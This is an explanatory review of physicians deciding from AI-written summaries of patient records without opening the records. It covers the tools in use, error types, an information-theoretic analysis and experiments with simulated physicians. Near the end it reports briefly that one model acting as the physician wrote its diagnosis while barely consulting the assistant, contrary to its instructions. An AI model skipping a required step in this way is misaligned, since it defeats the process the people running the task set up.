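# Clinical decisions made from AI-written guidance without sight of the patient record

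## The workflow, its variants and the terms needed to judge it

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can summarize a patient's medical record for a physician. Several American hospitals have begun using such tools daily since 2025, mainly to save reading time. A physician can use the summary as a guide to reading the record, or can make a decision from the summary without opening the record. A physician who does the latter relies on the model to select which facts about the patient matter, a judgement physicians used to make themselves.

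Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues (2025), in *MEDGELLAN*, designed a bare version of this workflow for emergency patients. A language model first reads the triage note, which holds the complaint and the vital signs on arrival, and sets out an initial suspicion. It then reads the radiologist's report on a chest X-ray, adjusts the suspicion, and writes a summary that grades the likely problems by confidence. The physician sees that text and nothing else, and names the diagnosis. (In the experiments so far, a second language model has played the physician.)

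Suppose the triage note describes a breathless patient with a fast pulse, a slight fever and a swollen left calf, and the radiologist reports a faint shadow at the base of the right lung. The model writes a paragraph that rates pneumonia as highly likely and heart failure as a moderate possibility. The physician diagnoses pneumonia. But the paragraph leaves out the swollen calf, and nothing in it would make a careful reader suspect an omission. The swollen calf suggests that a blood clot has travelled from the leg to the lung, which can also cause the fever and the shadow.

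The *record* is the source material on a patient: notes, test results, images, or the transcript of a consultation. *Guidance* is text that a model writes from the record to help a physician decide. It may include a recommended diagnosis. A *draft* is model-written text that a clinician has to check and sign, such as a discharge summary or a reply to a patient. In *guidance-only review*, the physician decides or signs off based on the guidance and cannot, or does not, open the record.

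### Four levels of access

Whether the swollen calf stays hidden depends on what the physician can consult besides the paragraph.

| Level | What the physician can consult | What happens to the swollen calf |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Guidance only | The model's text | It stays hidden |
| 2. Guidance plus questions | The text, and the model's answers about the record | It comes out if the physician asks about the legs and the model answers correctly |
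| 3. Guidance with part of the source beside it | The text, and the passages that support its claims | It stays hidden unless it happens to stand in one of those passages |
| 4. Guidance with the full record open | Everything | It comes out if the physician reads the triage note |

Questions help only as far as the physician knows what to ask. Banerjee and colleagues describe a design by Sayin and colleagues (2025) in which the physician starts with little more than the patient's chief complaint and gets the rest by questioning, over several turns, a model that has the entire clinical note. A physician who already suspects a clot will ask about the patient's legs, but one who has just read a confident paragraph about pneumonia may not. The model also writes the answers, which can be wrong in the same ways as its guidance.

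At level 3 the software attaches evidence to what the model has written. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) describes a summary in which clicking any sentence opens the original note alongside, scrolls to the matching line and highlights it. The researchers tried it with 46 medical students and physicians, using invented patient charts. Participants said that ordinary citations tend to identify only the document, so the reader has to search for the passage, and that the single click spared them this search. The software highlights the line closest in meaning to the summary sentence. That line may still contradict the summary, so the reader has to compare the two. The researchers measured how usable participants found the interface but did not test whether it helped them catch errors. Designs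 of this kind also cannot attach a link to a fact that the summary leaves out.

A physician who could open the full record but doesn't has seen only what a physician at level 1 sees, so the workflow should be judged as level 1, whatever the software permits. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026), a survey of staff at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania, gives some idea of how often people skip checking AI output. The 56 respondents who used generative AI for documentation at least weekly reported checking, on average, 70% of its outputs line by line before putting them into the record. Those who trusted the tools more reported checking less. The figure is only a loose guide to diagnosis, because it mostly concerns letters and discharge summaries that staff wrote with ChatGPT, and many of them probably knew the patients. It is also self-reported, and people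 tend to overstate their own diligence, so the true share may be lower.

### Why hospitals want this, and what current tools let the clinician open

Patient records have become too long to read in the time available. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, cite evidence that clinical notes grew 60% longer over a decade and that clinicians spend more than five minutes reviewing one patient's chart. At that rate, a clinic of twenty patients requires over an hour and a half of reading.

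Scout, a tool that searches and summarizes the patient record, appears to save time. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues had 20 clinicians and other staff at Duke University's health system complete set tasks on patient charts, half with Scout and half with the record alone. Tasks took about 6.0 minutes with Scout and 9.7 without, even though the researchers asked participants to verify their work when using it. Senior physicians who did not know which method had produced each answer scored the two about equally.

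A machine search can also find what a human reader misses. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford case in which almost 70 laboratory stains had failed to identify the type of cancer in a lymph node biopsy. Stanford's tool, ChatEHR, found a diagnosis from another institution in the patient's record, which led the specialists to a definitive answer. Any argument for reading the whole record by hand has to account for such cases, because people also overlook things in long records.

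Many American hospitals use Epic's record system, which has built-in summaries. Epic's *AI for Clinicians* describes one for inpatients that picks out important recent changes in the patient's data. An Epic spokesperson said its inpatient and outpatient summaries were used over 16 million times a month, in an article that the Connecticut Hospital Association's *DAILY NEWS CLIP* (2026) carried in January. The spokesperson also said a conversational version was planned for the following months.

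Epic's chart summarization works from a selection of notes. In the version that Kahl and colleagues tested at UC San Diego in 2024, the physician picked notes from a list in the chart, and the tool could handle only 8,192 tokens (word fragments) of notes and summary together. One physician found that it covered just two notes. UCLA tested a newer version in 2026, in a 90-day trial with 284 outpatient clinicians before a system-wide roll-out. According to the trial's registry entry, reproduced in Syfrah (2026), this version selects recent notes automatically unless the clinician chooses others, up to 24,000 characters (around 4,000 words) or 30 notes. An important fact can therefore be left out before the model writes anything. The tool does not store its summaries in the chart, so a colleague who opens the chart later will not find the text that the physician read. The trial's primary aim,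 according to UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, is to measure the clinicians' own ratings of their workload.

ChatEHR is a chat window in a tab of the patient record. The clinician chooses which types of data the model receives and from what period, then asks questions. Stanford opened it to about 7,000 physicians and other practitioners in September 2025, and over the next three months about 1,075 trained users held 23,000 sessions. Users who knew consumer chatbots had expected more from it, including citations. In about three quarters of the sessions, the clinician asked one question and did not follow up on the answer.

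Duke's Scout comes closest to level 3 by design. Every claim in its answers carries a citation, which opens an "evidence card" with the source note or test value when clicked. It does not diagnose or recommend treatment. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, counted 2,635 users and 80,465 tasks over eleven months, with more than nine in ten tasks for direct patient care. During testing, Scout's developers found a rare fault that could have let the model answer without any evidence, and they moved the evidence check to just before the answer. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, name another tool in use, Chart Hero at Penn Medicine.

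The Epic tool, ChatEHR and Scout all run inside the record system and leave the record available to the clinician, so each nominally operates at level 4. Whether a given decision was made at level 4 or level 1 depends on the clinician's habits, which the hospitals try to shape through training. Stanford uses a training video to stress that users must verify the output before relying on it, and Duke requires a course of about eleven minutes. Kahl and colleagues advise physicians to treat a summary as a starting point when time is short and never as a replacement for reading the chart, but session counts cannot measure how many follow that advice.

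### Terms for errors and for the people who miss them

An *omission* is a clinically important fact that is in the record but missing from the model's text. One of the San Diego physicians noticed that a summary left out a patient's work-up for a kidney transplant, which one of the summarized notes mentioned. A summary can also omit the reasons for a treatment. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* analyses an online discussion about a rehabilitation clinician who received a well-written AI discharge summary that listed a patient's new drugs but did not explain an unusual combination of painkillers. Lin and colleagues explain that omissions are the harder errors to find because a checker has no fixed set of claims to verify and must first work out from the record what the text should include.

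A *false statement* is something in the model's text that the record contradicts or does not support. A cardiologist's note in San Diego recorded severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, but the summary described it as moderate. False statements can be very plausible. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a rater found a summary that attributed an increase in a diabetes drug to "worsening control". The repeat blood test had not yet been done, and the dose was raised because the patient tolerated the lower one.

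Researchers use several terms for false statements, including hallucination, confabulation and commission error, and usage varies between studies. Shah and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for a statement with no basis in the source and use "inaccuracy" for one that contradicts it. By their definitions, the aortic stenosis error is an inaccuracy, but Kahl and colleagues classified it as a hallucination. Readers comparing hallucination rates across studies should check each study's definition first.

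The *catch rate* is the share of faulty texts that the reviewer corrects or rejects. If ten draft discharge summaries each contain a wrong dose of a blood thinner and the physician corrects six, the catch rate is 60%. A *false alarm* occurs when a physician "corrects" a dose that was already right, or an automatic checker flags it as wrong. Researchers measuring catch rates often insert mistakes themselves, called *planted errors*, so that they know how many there are to find.

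*Over-reliance* means accepting wrong advice that one would have rejected, or not needed, when working alone. For example, a physician has over-relied on the model if they would have ordered a scan for a clot after reading the triage note, but settle for pneumonia after reading the model's paragraph. One cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to favour a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* reports that researchers at NYU Langone Health suspected this bias when residents edited AI-written hospital summaries less than physician-written ones, although attending physicians found more inaccuracies in the AI-written summaries. A physician at level 1 can accept wrong advice without this bias, because they have no other evidence to weigh against it.

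### The human precedent: curbside consultations

Physicians gave advice on patients they had not examined, without reading their records, long before language models existed. In a *curbside consultation*, a physician describes a patient to a colleague, often in a corridor or by telephone, and asks for an opinion. The colleague can ask questions, which makes this a human form of level 2.

*Prospective comparison of curbside versus formal consultations* (2013) tested how well curbside consultation works. The study ran for a year at Denver Health, a 500-bed public hospital, where 18 hospitalists (physicians who specialize in hospital patients) took the requests. A hospitalist who received a curbside request could ask any question but could not open the patient's record before giving advice. Within hours, a second hospitalist, who had been told only the patient's identity and the question, examined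 the same patient, read the record and gave separate advice. The two then met and compared what each had known and recommended.

Of 50 requests, 47 led to both kinds of consultation. In 24 of those 47, the spoken account was inaccurate, incomplete or both. Information was missing in 16 cases and wrong in 13.

| Outcome of the formal consultation | Spoken account accurate and complete (23 patients) | Spoken account faulty (24 patients) |
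|---|---|---|
| Advice differed from the curbside advice | 7 (30%) | 19 (79%) |
| Patient's management changed | 6 (26%) | 22 (92%) |
| The change was major | 0 | 10 |

Across all 47 patients, advice differed in 26 and management changed in 28; the second figure is higher because the formal consultation sometimes uncovered problems that nobody had asked about. (The article's abstract gives 28 for differing advice, but the results table has 26.)

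The column for accurate accounts provides a baseline. Two competent physicians disagreed in almost a third of those cases, so only disagreement above that rate can be attributed to faulty information, and even that excess may be partly due to harder patients. The hospitalists judged their own disagreements, although an independent physician who reviewed the cases reached a similar total. The second hospitalist had examined the patient as well as read the record, so the study overstates what the record alone would have added. A model that works from written notes will not make the same mistakes as a resident who speaks from memory, so the 51% rate of faulty accounts is weak evidence of how often guidance is wrong.

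An AI that writes guidance without seeing the patient record is in a similar position to the hospitalist. The researchers found no detectable link between a faulty account and the requesting service, the speaker's seniority or the number of questions the hospitalist asked, although 47 cases are too few to rule out a modest effect. In one case the colleague asked only when to repeat a chest X-ray for a patient with low oxygen. The patient had sepsis from a drug-resistant organism, and the formal consultation changed the antibiotics.

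## Working out what is lost when guidance replaces the record

The Denver figures describe conversations between physicians at one hospital. Two mathematical results apply to any text that a person or a model writes from any record, and they limit how good guidance can be for an ideal reader. Real physicians are short of time, so they can sometimes decide better from guidance than from the full record.

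### The limit on what guidance can carry

Everything the model knows about a particular patient comes from the record. The patient's condition can therefore influence the guidance only by way of the record, which mathematicians write as condition → record → guidance. Whenever such a chain holds, so does the *data-processing inequality*, a basic theorem of information theory:

I(condition; guidance) ≤ I(condition; record)

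Here I stands for mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The formula means that a reader cannot learn more about the patient's condition from the guidance than from the record, however well the model summarizes or reasons.

David Blackwell, an American statistician, proved a companion result about decisions in 1951. If the guidance draws on no information about the patient beyond the record, then for any set of options and any weighting of harms and benefits, the best use of the record does at least as well on average as the best use of the guidance. A physician with unlimited attention would therefore do no better, on average, with the guidance than with the record.

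*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a source as the largest reduction in expected harm that anyone could achieve by using it, compared with choosing the same action for every patient. The loss from reviewing only the guidance is then the value of the record minus the value of the guidance. By Blackwell's result, this loss is never negative, and it is zero if the guidance keeps everything that bears on the decision.

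Both results apply to a reader who knows what every finding implies. A model may know that an unusual pair of blood results points to a rare disease when the physician does not. Its guidance can then improve the decision by supplying medical knowledge, even though it cannot supply new facts about the patient.

### A disease with two findings

Suppose that 20% of patients with a certain complaint have a disease. Two findings, X and Y, each occur in 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it, and the two are independent once disease status is known. Among 1,000 patients, the numbers are as follows.

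| Findings in the record | Sick | Well | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both X and Y | 128 | 32 | 80% |
| Only one of them | 64 | 256 | 20% |
| Neither | 8 | 512 | 1.5% |

A physician who wants to be right as often as possible diagnoses the disease only in patients with both findings. This rule correctly classifies 128 sick and 768 well patients, an accuracy of 89.6%.

Now suppose the guidance omits Y. Among patients with X, 160 are sick and 160 are well, so either diagnosis would be right half the time. Among those without X, only 40 of 680 are sick. The best achievable accuracy is 80%, which a physician could match without reading the guidance by never diagnosing the disease.

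Thus neither X nor Y improves accuracy alone, but together they raise it by 9.6 percentage points. Amin and colleagues show that sources can be far more useful together than separately. Their example is a rare disease for which neither the physician's evidence nor the AI's is strong enough to justify treatment by itself. A reviewer who judges an omission by whether the missing fact would have settled the matter on its own will miss such losses. Measures of how much information a summary retains can also mislead. X and Y together carry 0.32 bits of information about the disease and X alone carries 0.18, so the guidance keeps more than half of the information but none of the gain in accuracy.

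The loss also depends on what the physician has to decide. If missing one sick patient does as much harm as treating five well ones, it makes sense to treat anyone whose probability of disease exceeds one in six, which includes patients with a single finding. In the last column below, each needless treatment counts as 1 and each missed patient as 5.

| What the physician sees | Best accuracy | Least harm per 1,000 patients |
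|---|---|---|
| Both findings | 89.6% | 328 |
| X only | 80% | 360 |
| A verdict: disease likely or unlikely | 89.6% | 392 |
| The exact probability | 89.6% | 328 |

The verdict loses no information that matters for accuracy, but it is worse for deciding treatment than the guidance that dropped Y, because it groups patients who have one finding with those who have none. A hospital that tests guidance on one question should not assume the result holds for another.

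Radiology reports can leave out information relevant to a decision. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) used chest X-rays, the radiologists' written reports on them, and predictions that five AI models had made from the images to test how well each source could predict the results of two blood tests for heart trouble. The reports and each model's predictions both contained information that the other lacked, so the images held information about the heart that was missing from the reports. Radiologists write their reports for purposes other than predicting blood tests, so this is not a criticism of them. But in the MEDGELLAN design, the language model receives the radiologist's report and never the X-ray, so some information may be lost before the model writes its guidance.

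### Accuracy without anything to check

The last row of the table describes guidance that gives only the correct probability (80%, 20% or 1.5%). For any decision about this disease, that number is as useful as the two findings, but it leaves the physician with nothing to check.

Suppose a patient has both findings, but the model misreads the record, takes Y to be absent and reports 20%. That number doesn't look odd, because it is the correct figure for 320 of the 1,000 patients. If the guidance had read "X present, Y absent, probability 20%", a physician who had examined the patient might have noticed the mistake. Even a physician who hadn't examined the patient could have checked whether the probability fit the stated findings.

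A text can preserve accuracy but remove *checkability*, the reader's ability to tell that the text is wrong about the patient at hand. A hospital can measure accuracy on past cases without involving a physician. Physicians are asked to sign off so that they can catch the cases in which the model has failed, and to do that they need information to compare with the model's output. A physician who receives only a probability can only act on it or guess, so the signature adds almost no protection.

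A bare number causes another problem when the physician has evidence of their own. Suppose the correct probability is 20% for a patient with X but not Y. The physician notices X at the bedside and raises the probability, not knowing that the model's estimate already includes it. X is four times as common in the sick as in the well, so the odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1 and the physician arrives at 50%. Amin and colleagues call this error correlation neglect. In their model, AI advice helps even a physician who makes this error, as long as the AI and the physician use mostly different evidence. With more overlap, a weak AI leaves the physician worse off than no AI. A physician at level 1 who has never met the patient cannot double-count in this way because they have no evidence of their own.

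Showing people where the AI's advice adds to what they know may help. Guo and colleagues had 421 people estimate house prices, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. One of the AI models used two features participants could not interpret. When the display highlighted the features that gave this model information people lacked, the average error fell by 6.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 with an ordinary explanation. The difference is modest and the task is far from medicine, but the improvement came from changing the explanation, not the model.

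When guidance lists findings, the reader must decide what to infer from a finding that is not listed. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) distinguishes a naive reader, who takes the listed facts at face value, from a sophisticated one, who also draws conclusions from what the list leaves out. If guidance reliably mentions every finding that is present, the sophisticated reader can conclude that Y is absent when it is not listed, and accuracy stays at 89.6%. If the guidance omits a finding that is present, the same inference makes a patient with an 80% probability of disease look like one with a 20% probability. Guidance is safer if it separates "calf swelling is recorded as absent" from "the record does not mention the legs".

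Guo and Spiess propose that software should select facts from the source and show them unaltered, instead of giving a prediction or a written summary. A language model may select the facts. Each fact is then as reliable as the record, even if the selection is poor. This would prevent most false statements, but it would not reduce omissions.

### How many errors get past the physician

The effect of checking can be put into a formula. Let e be the share of texts with an important error, and v the share of those errors that are visible in the text itself, such as an impossible dose. Let d be the catch rate for visible errors. The other errors are hidden: an omitted calf swelling, or a wrong but plausible date. A physician can catch these only by opening the record, which happens with probability r, and the catch rate is then c. The share of texts that still contain an error after review is

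e[1 − v·d − (1 − v)·r·c]

In this example, e = 0.10, v = 0.4, d = 0.5 and c = 0.6. These values are illustrative, and measured error and catch rates vary widely between tasks. Of 1,000 texts, 100 contain an important error. The error is visible in 40 of them, and the physician catches 20 of those. It is hidden in the other 60, where the outcome depends on r.

| Chance that the physician opens the record (r) | Hidden errors caught | Errors remaining per 1,000 texts |
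|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 69 |
| 1 | 36 | 44 |

At r = 0 (level 1), even a physician who catches every visible error leaves 60 errors, so training people to read guidance more attentively cannot bring the number below that. A guidance-only workflow would need a model with an error share of 5.5% instead of 10% to match the 44 errors that remain when physicians always open the record.

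The middle row roughly matches the result of one experiment. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) asked eight physicians 19 questions about the history of each of eight patients with heart failure. The physicians had only the record for some patients, and had both the record and a model's summary for others. When they had both, they answered 69.5% of the questions from the summary alone, which corresponds to an r of about 0.3. The share was 83% for questions about past heart procedures and 28% for questions about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common class of heart drug.

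An average like this probably overstates r for hidden errors. Physicians have most reason to open the record when the text looks wrong, which it doesn't when the error is hidden. The formula also treats all errors as equally serious and ignores false alarms. It is useful for comparing designs, but it cannot predict how many patients will be harmed.

### When the physician has no time to read the record

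The comparison so far assumes that someone reads the record properly, which favours the record. Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024), in *Call me Dr Ishmael*, counted the notes available to physicians at two emergency departments in Wisconsin. In 2006 the median patient had 5 earlier notes and 1,735 words. By 2022 the median was 359 notes and 58,662 words, not counting laboratory and radiology reports. At 240 words a minute, that is four hours of reading. Emergency physicians often take three or more new patients an hour, so they can give the record a few minutes at most.

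Physicians with scheduled appointments also leave most notes unopened. In *Electronic health record note review in an outpatient specialty clinic*, Chen, Hribar and colleagues (2021) studied access logs from 9,775 follow-up visits to an eye clinic. The ophthalmologists opened a median of one note per visit and an average of 2.6% of the available notes.

The fair comparison is therefore between guidance and a hurried reading. In the example of the disease with two findings, a physician skimming the record might see X but notice Y only half the time. Accuracy would then be 84.8%, midway between 89.6% and 80%. With guidance that drops Y in one patient out of ten, it would be 88.6%. Blackwell's result still holds, but it compares ideal readers, and a physician who skims uses only part of the record. In this example, guidance is more accurate whenever the model drops Y less often than the physician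 would have missed it.

Some evidence suggests that models meet this condition. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, British general practitioners and GPT-4 each summarized 70 invented patient records in about 100 words. Other practitioners, who had the full records and did not know who had written each summary, found that GPT-4 was less likely to leave out something important. They still rated the human summaries slightly higher overall, partly because GPT-4 included more superfluous detail. The practitioners who wrote summaries took a median of seven minutes to read each record. British appointments usually last only ten minutes, so physicians in a real clinic would probably omit more. Models have also improved greatly since GPT-4 wrote its summaries in the winter of 2023–24.

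The physicians in Verma and colleagues' experiment answered 86.7% of the questions correctly with the summary and record, and 88.1% with the record alone. The difference could easily be due to chance, but with only eight physicians, the experiment could not have ruled out a modest loss. The test also favoured the summaries, because they followed a template of facts that matter in heart failure and the questions were about heart failure. Leaving out a blood clot or a drug allergy that was not in the template would not have affected the score.

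*Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion from economic theory. It studies a well-meaning sender who provides information to a reader when reading takes effort. Providing everything is always best if only one issue is at stake, but with several issues, holding some information back can help because the reader may otherwise focus on the wrong things. A physician facing 359 notes has that problem. But the argument applies only if the sender can identify which issues matter for the decision, and a model that summarizes a record before anyone has made a diagnosis may be unable to do so.

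Guidance can also change how much the physician reads. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, show that correct advice can worsen even a perfectly rational physician's decisions. In their example, 10% of patients are severely ill and gain 3 units of benefit from a treatment. Another 30% are mildly ill and gain 1 unit each, while the treatment harms the remaining 60% by 3 units each. A physician without AI finds it worthwhile to investigate before deciding, and the average benefit is 0.364 per patient. When an AI identifies the severely ill without error but gives no information about the rest, the physician treats the severely ill. Treatment would harm two in three of the other patients, and further investigation is no longer worth the effort, so the physician treats none of them. The average benefit drops to 0.300, a loss of 17.6%, because the mildly ill patients whom an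 investigation would have found go untreated.

This requires at least three possible conditions, which most diagnostic problems have, so it cannot happen when the only question is whether the patient has one particular disease. In the formula, r may fall as guidance gets better. If a new model cuts the error share from 10% to 8%, and physicians respond by opening three records in ten instead of all of them, remaining errors rise from 44 to 55. Chen, Lin and Huang advise organizations to log record review and follow-up tests alongside final decisions, which would reveal a drop in r.

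Requiring physicians to open every record helps little if they have no time to read it. If the catch rate for hidden errors falls from 60% to 20% because everyone skims, 68 errors remain, about as many as when physicians open three records in ten and read them carefully.

It may work better to choose which records to open. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, estimate how much an extra piece of information would reduce human error in each case, and show it only where the expected gain is largest. In their tests on existing data, this did better than always or never showing the information. The real data were emails and photographs, so the method is untested on patients. In the example with 1,000 texts, suppose physicians have time to read 300 records properly. If those included all 60 patients with hidden errors, 44 errors would remain, the same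 as with every record open, whereas a random choice would leave 69. No hospital could choose that well, because the text doesn't show what it omits. Giacchetta and colleagues also found signs that people follow information less when software presents it unasked than when they request it, so a physician may give little attention to a record that opens automatically.

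## Deciding from guidance alone: what the experiments tested

In principle, a physician with little time may decide better from good guidance than from the record. Researchers have only partly tested this. Many of the designs closest to guidance-only review come from one group at the universities of Trento and Pisa, and in most of its experiments a language model or a simpler program stood in for the physician.

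### Learning to guide

A common way to divide diagnosis between people and machines is *learning to defer*, in which a model decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a physician. Of 100 chest X-rays, it might decide 80 and hand over 20. In *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023) objected that people tend to trust the machine's decisions too readily and get no help with the cases it hands over, which are often the hardest. They proposed *learning to guide*, in which the model writes guidance on all 100 X-rays and the physician decides every case.

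In the original proposal, the physician was to have both the X-ray and the text. Two years later, MEDGELLAN withheld the raw data. This line of research therefore moved from level 4 to level 1, and results from the earlier systems don't automatically apply to MEDGELLAN.

The group also argues that learning to guide prevents automation bias because a human makes every decision, but that seems too strong. Guidance that pneumonia is highly likely is close to a recommendation, and a physician can accept it with as little thought as they would a verdict. None of the group's learning-to-guide experiments measured how often the decision-maker followed wrong guidance.

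A model trained on radiology reports learns to imitate reports, whether or not the wording helps anyone decide. Banerjee, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Guide Human Decision Makers with Vision-Language Models*, tried to fix this with SLOG, a method that trains the model on the quality of the decisions its text leads to. It has four steps:

1. Start with a model that can already write the findings section of a radiology report from a chest X-ray.
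2. Have a decision-maker diagnose a limited number of cases with the help of such texts, and mark each decision right or wrong. With 14 possible labels, each case yields 14 marks.
3. Train a second model, the surrogate, to predict those marks from the X-ray and the text. The surrogate can then rate any number of new texts without a physician.
4. Freeze the surrogate and adjust the writing model so that its texts get higher predicted ratings.

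The last step minimizes

(mismatch with radiologists' reports) − λ × (average predicted decision quality)

where λ sets the weight of the second term. Without the first term, the writing model could drift towards phrases that score well with the surrogate but have nothing to do with the X-ray.

In the experiments, a program made the decisions in step 2. The researchers tried SLOG on three writing models and scored the resulting diagnoses by *precision* (the share of reported findings that are correct), *recall* (the share of true findings that are reported) and *F1*, which combines the two and is high only if both are. On a scale of 0 to 100, SLOG raised F1 by 0.7 to 1.9 points compared with the same models given extra ordinary training.

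One physician, a pulmonologist with three years of experience, also diagnosed 55 cases twice, once from SLOG's guidance and once from a comparison model's. The physician saw the texts in mixed order and did not know which model had written which.

| | Comparison model | SLOG |
|---|---|---|
| True findings reported (of 100) | 36 | 46 |
| Absent findings reported | 108 | 143 |
| Pneumonias recognized (of 9) | 0 | 1 |
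| F1 | 29.5 | 31.8 |

The researchers point out that SLOG's extra errors were mostly false positives, which they consider less risky than missed findings. But the pulmonologist missed more than half of the true findings, including eight of nine pneumonias.

This may be the closest the group comes to a human physician at level 1, although the paper does not state whether the pulmonologist also saw the X-rays. The test had no arm with the X-ray alone, so it compares two kinds of guidance and cannot show what is lost in the guidance. With one physician and 55 cases, the difference in F1 could easily be due to chance. The scores are also low partly because the writing models were small and specialized, and one dated from 2020. Current models would probably do better.

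### MEDGELLAN's test with simulated physicians

MEDGELLAN needs no training of its own. Banerjee and colleagues had a general-purpose model, Llama 3 70B, write the guidance from the triage note followed by the radiologist's report. The prompt, modelled on Bayesian reasoning, instructed the model to weigh each radiology finding by its diagnostic importance and not to give a final diagnosis or diagnostic codes.

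The test covered 1,366 hospital admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public database of American hospital records. The correct answers were the codes the hospital assigned at discharge, usually several per patient. The researchers scored answers at two levels: broad groups, such as diseases of the respiratory system, and narrower categories, such as type 1 diabetes.

Four language models acted as the physician. Each diagnosed the patients under three conditions: from the triage note, from the triage note and radiology report, and from the guidance alone. The table gives F1 for the broad groups on a scale of 0 to 1, pooled over all patients (micro-averaged), with precision and recall in brackets.

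| Simulated physician | Triage note | Triage note and radiology report | Guidance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.35 (0.64, 0.24) | 0.24 (0.57, 0.15) | 0.48 (0.64, 0.38) |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.41 (0.74, 0.28) | 0.39 (0.72, 0.27) | 0.50 (0.65, 0.40) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.36 (0.81, 0.23) | 0.31 (0.78, 0.19) | 0.42 (0.72, 0.30) |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.36 (0.67, 0.25) | 0.36 (0.60, 0.26) | 0.40 (0.59, 0.30) |

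Guidance gave the highest F1 with all four models. It also did so for the narrower categories, though the scores there were low. With Llama 3 70B as the physician, F1 was 0.22 from guidance and 0.18 from the two documents.

For patients who have 100 correct broad groups between them, Llama 3 70B would list about 38 groups from the two documents, 27 of them correct. From the guidance it would list about 62, 40 of them correct. It would therefore give 13 more correct answers, but the number of wrong ones would double from 11 to 22. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong diagnosis does, which F1 does not measure.

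These results don't show that guidance is better than the record, because guidance was compared with simulated physicians that read raw documents poorly. When the radiology report was added to the triage note, F1 fell in 12 of 16 comparisons across four models, two levels of detail and two ways of averaging. An ideal reader would do no worse with the report than without it.

When Llama 3 70B played the physician, it had also written the guidance, so the guidance couldn't have supplied medical knowledge the model lacked. The gain probably came from the extra round of written reasoning, which often helps language models, and from the format, because a text that grades several possible problems prompts the reader to name more diagnoses. A human physician who already reasons through a case before deciding might gain less.

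The discharge codes may also favour long lists of conditions. Sayin, Baris Schlicht and colleagues used records from the same database in *MedSyn*, and physicians they consulted explained that hospitals tend to code all of a patient's acute and chronic conditions, including some unrelated to the current complaint. A simulated physician can therefore score better by naming more conditions without getting closer to the reason for the visit.

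MEDGELLAN's test had no condition with deliberately wrong guidance, and the researchers didn't report separate results for cases in which the guidance happened to be wrong. The test therefore doesn't measure how often people catch wrong guidance. It also doesn't test the main practical argument for guidance, that records are too long to read, because the raw input was only two documents.

### When software rules out conditions first

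*Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues, 2026) describes CONFGUIDE, a system meant to shorten guidance, which is tiring to read when it covers every possible condition. A classifier scores a chest X-ray for 14 labels and drops those below a threshold. Another model, MedGemma 27B, then writes reasons for and against each remaining label. The decision-maker sees the X-ray and these arguments but can't reinstate a dropped label, even if the X-ray shows that condition.

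The researchers set the threshold by *conformal risk control*, a statistical method that uses cases with known answers to cap the average share of true findings that the software drops. The cap holds if new cases resemble the old ones, but here it was 45%, which allowed the software to drop almost half of the true findings on average. On 500 test images, it dropped an average of 43% of each image's true findings. Nearly half of all the dropped findings were tubes and other medical devices, which makes the figure less alarming, but the rest were signs of disease or injury, or findings that a scan was normal.

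The researchers chose 45% because the results were most stable around that value. A cap of 10% to 15% would have reduced the loss to about 9%, but the software would have kept 11.6 of the 14 labels for the average image, so the guidance would hardly have been shorter. Buyers of such a system need to know both how much the software omits and how much the physician still has to read.

Two language models played the doctor. Adding the guidance to the X-ray raised F1 from 47.1 to 50.8 for one and from 42.3 to 48.9 for the other. The average does not reveal a serious failure on pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that can need emergency treatment. Nine of the test images showed one. The software kept the label for eight of them, but both models, given the X-ray and the guidance, rejected it in all eight.

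### Physicians who start with little and ask questions

Sayin and colleagues used 1,000 MIMIC-IV records to simulate their level 2 design, in which the physician starts from the chief complaint and questions a model that has the clinical note. One language model played the physician, and another played an assistant that gave an initial evaluation and answered questions until the physician was ready to write the diagnosis.

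In the comparison arm, the simulated physician diagnosed from the chief complaint without any dialogue. No arm had the physician read the full note, so the experiment can show whether asking questions is better than having almost no information, but not whether it is as good as reading the note. Most of the 25 open models the researchers examined also struggled to keep up a dialogue. A version of DeepSeek-R1 often wrote the diagnosis after barely consulting the assistant, although its instructions required a consultation. Simulated physicians of this kind are weak evidence of how a real physician would use the chance to ask questions.

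Sayin, Vo Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human-LLM Dialogue Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Emergency Care*, later tested the system with three senior physicians and four residents, using 52 cases from MIMIC-IV in sessions with and without AI assistance. In the assisted sessions, the physicians at first saw only the chief complaint and then questioned a model that had the full record.

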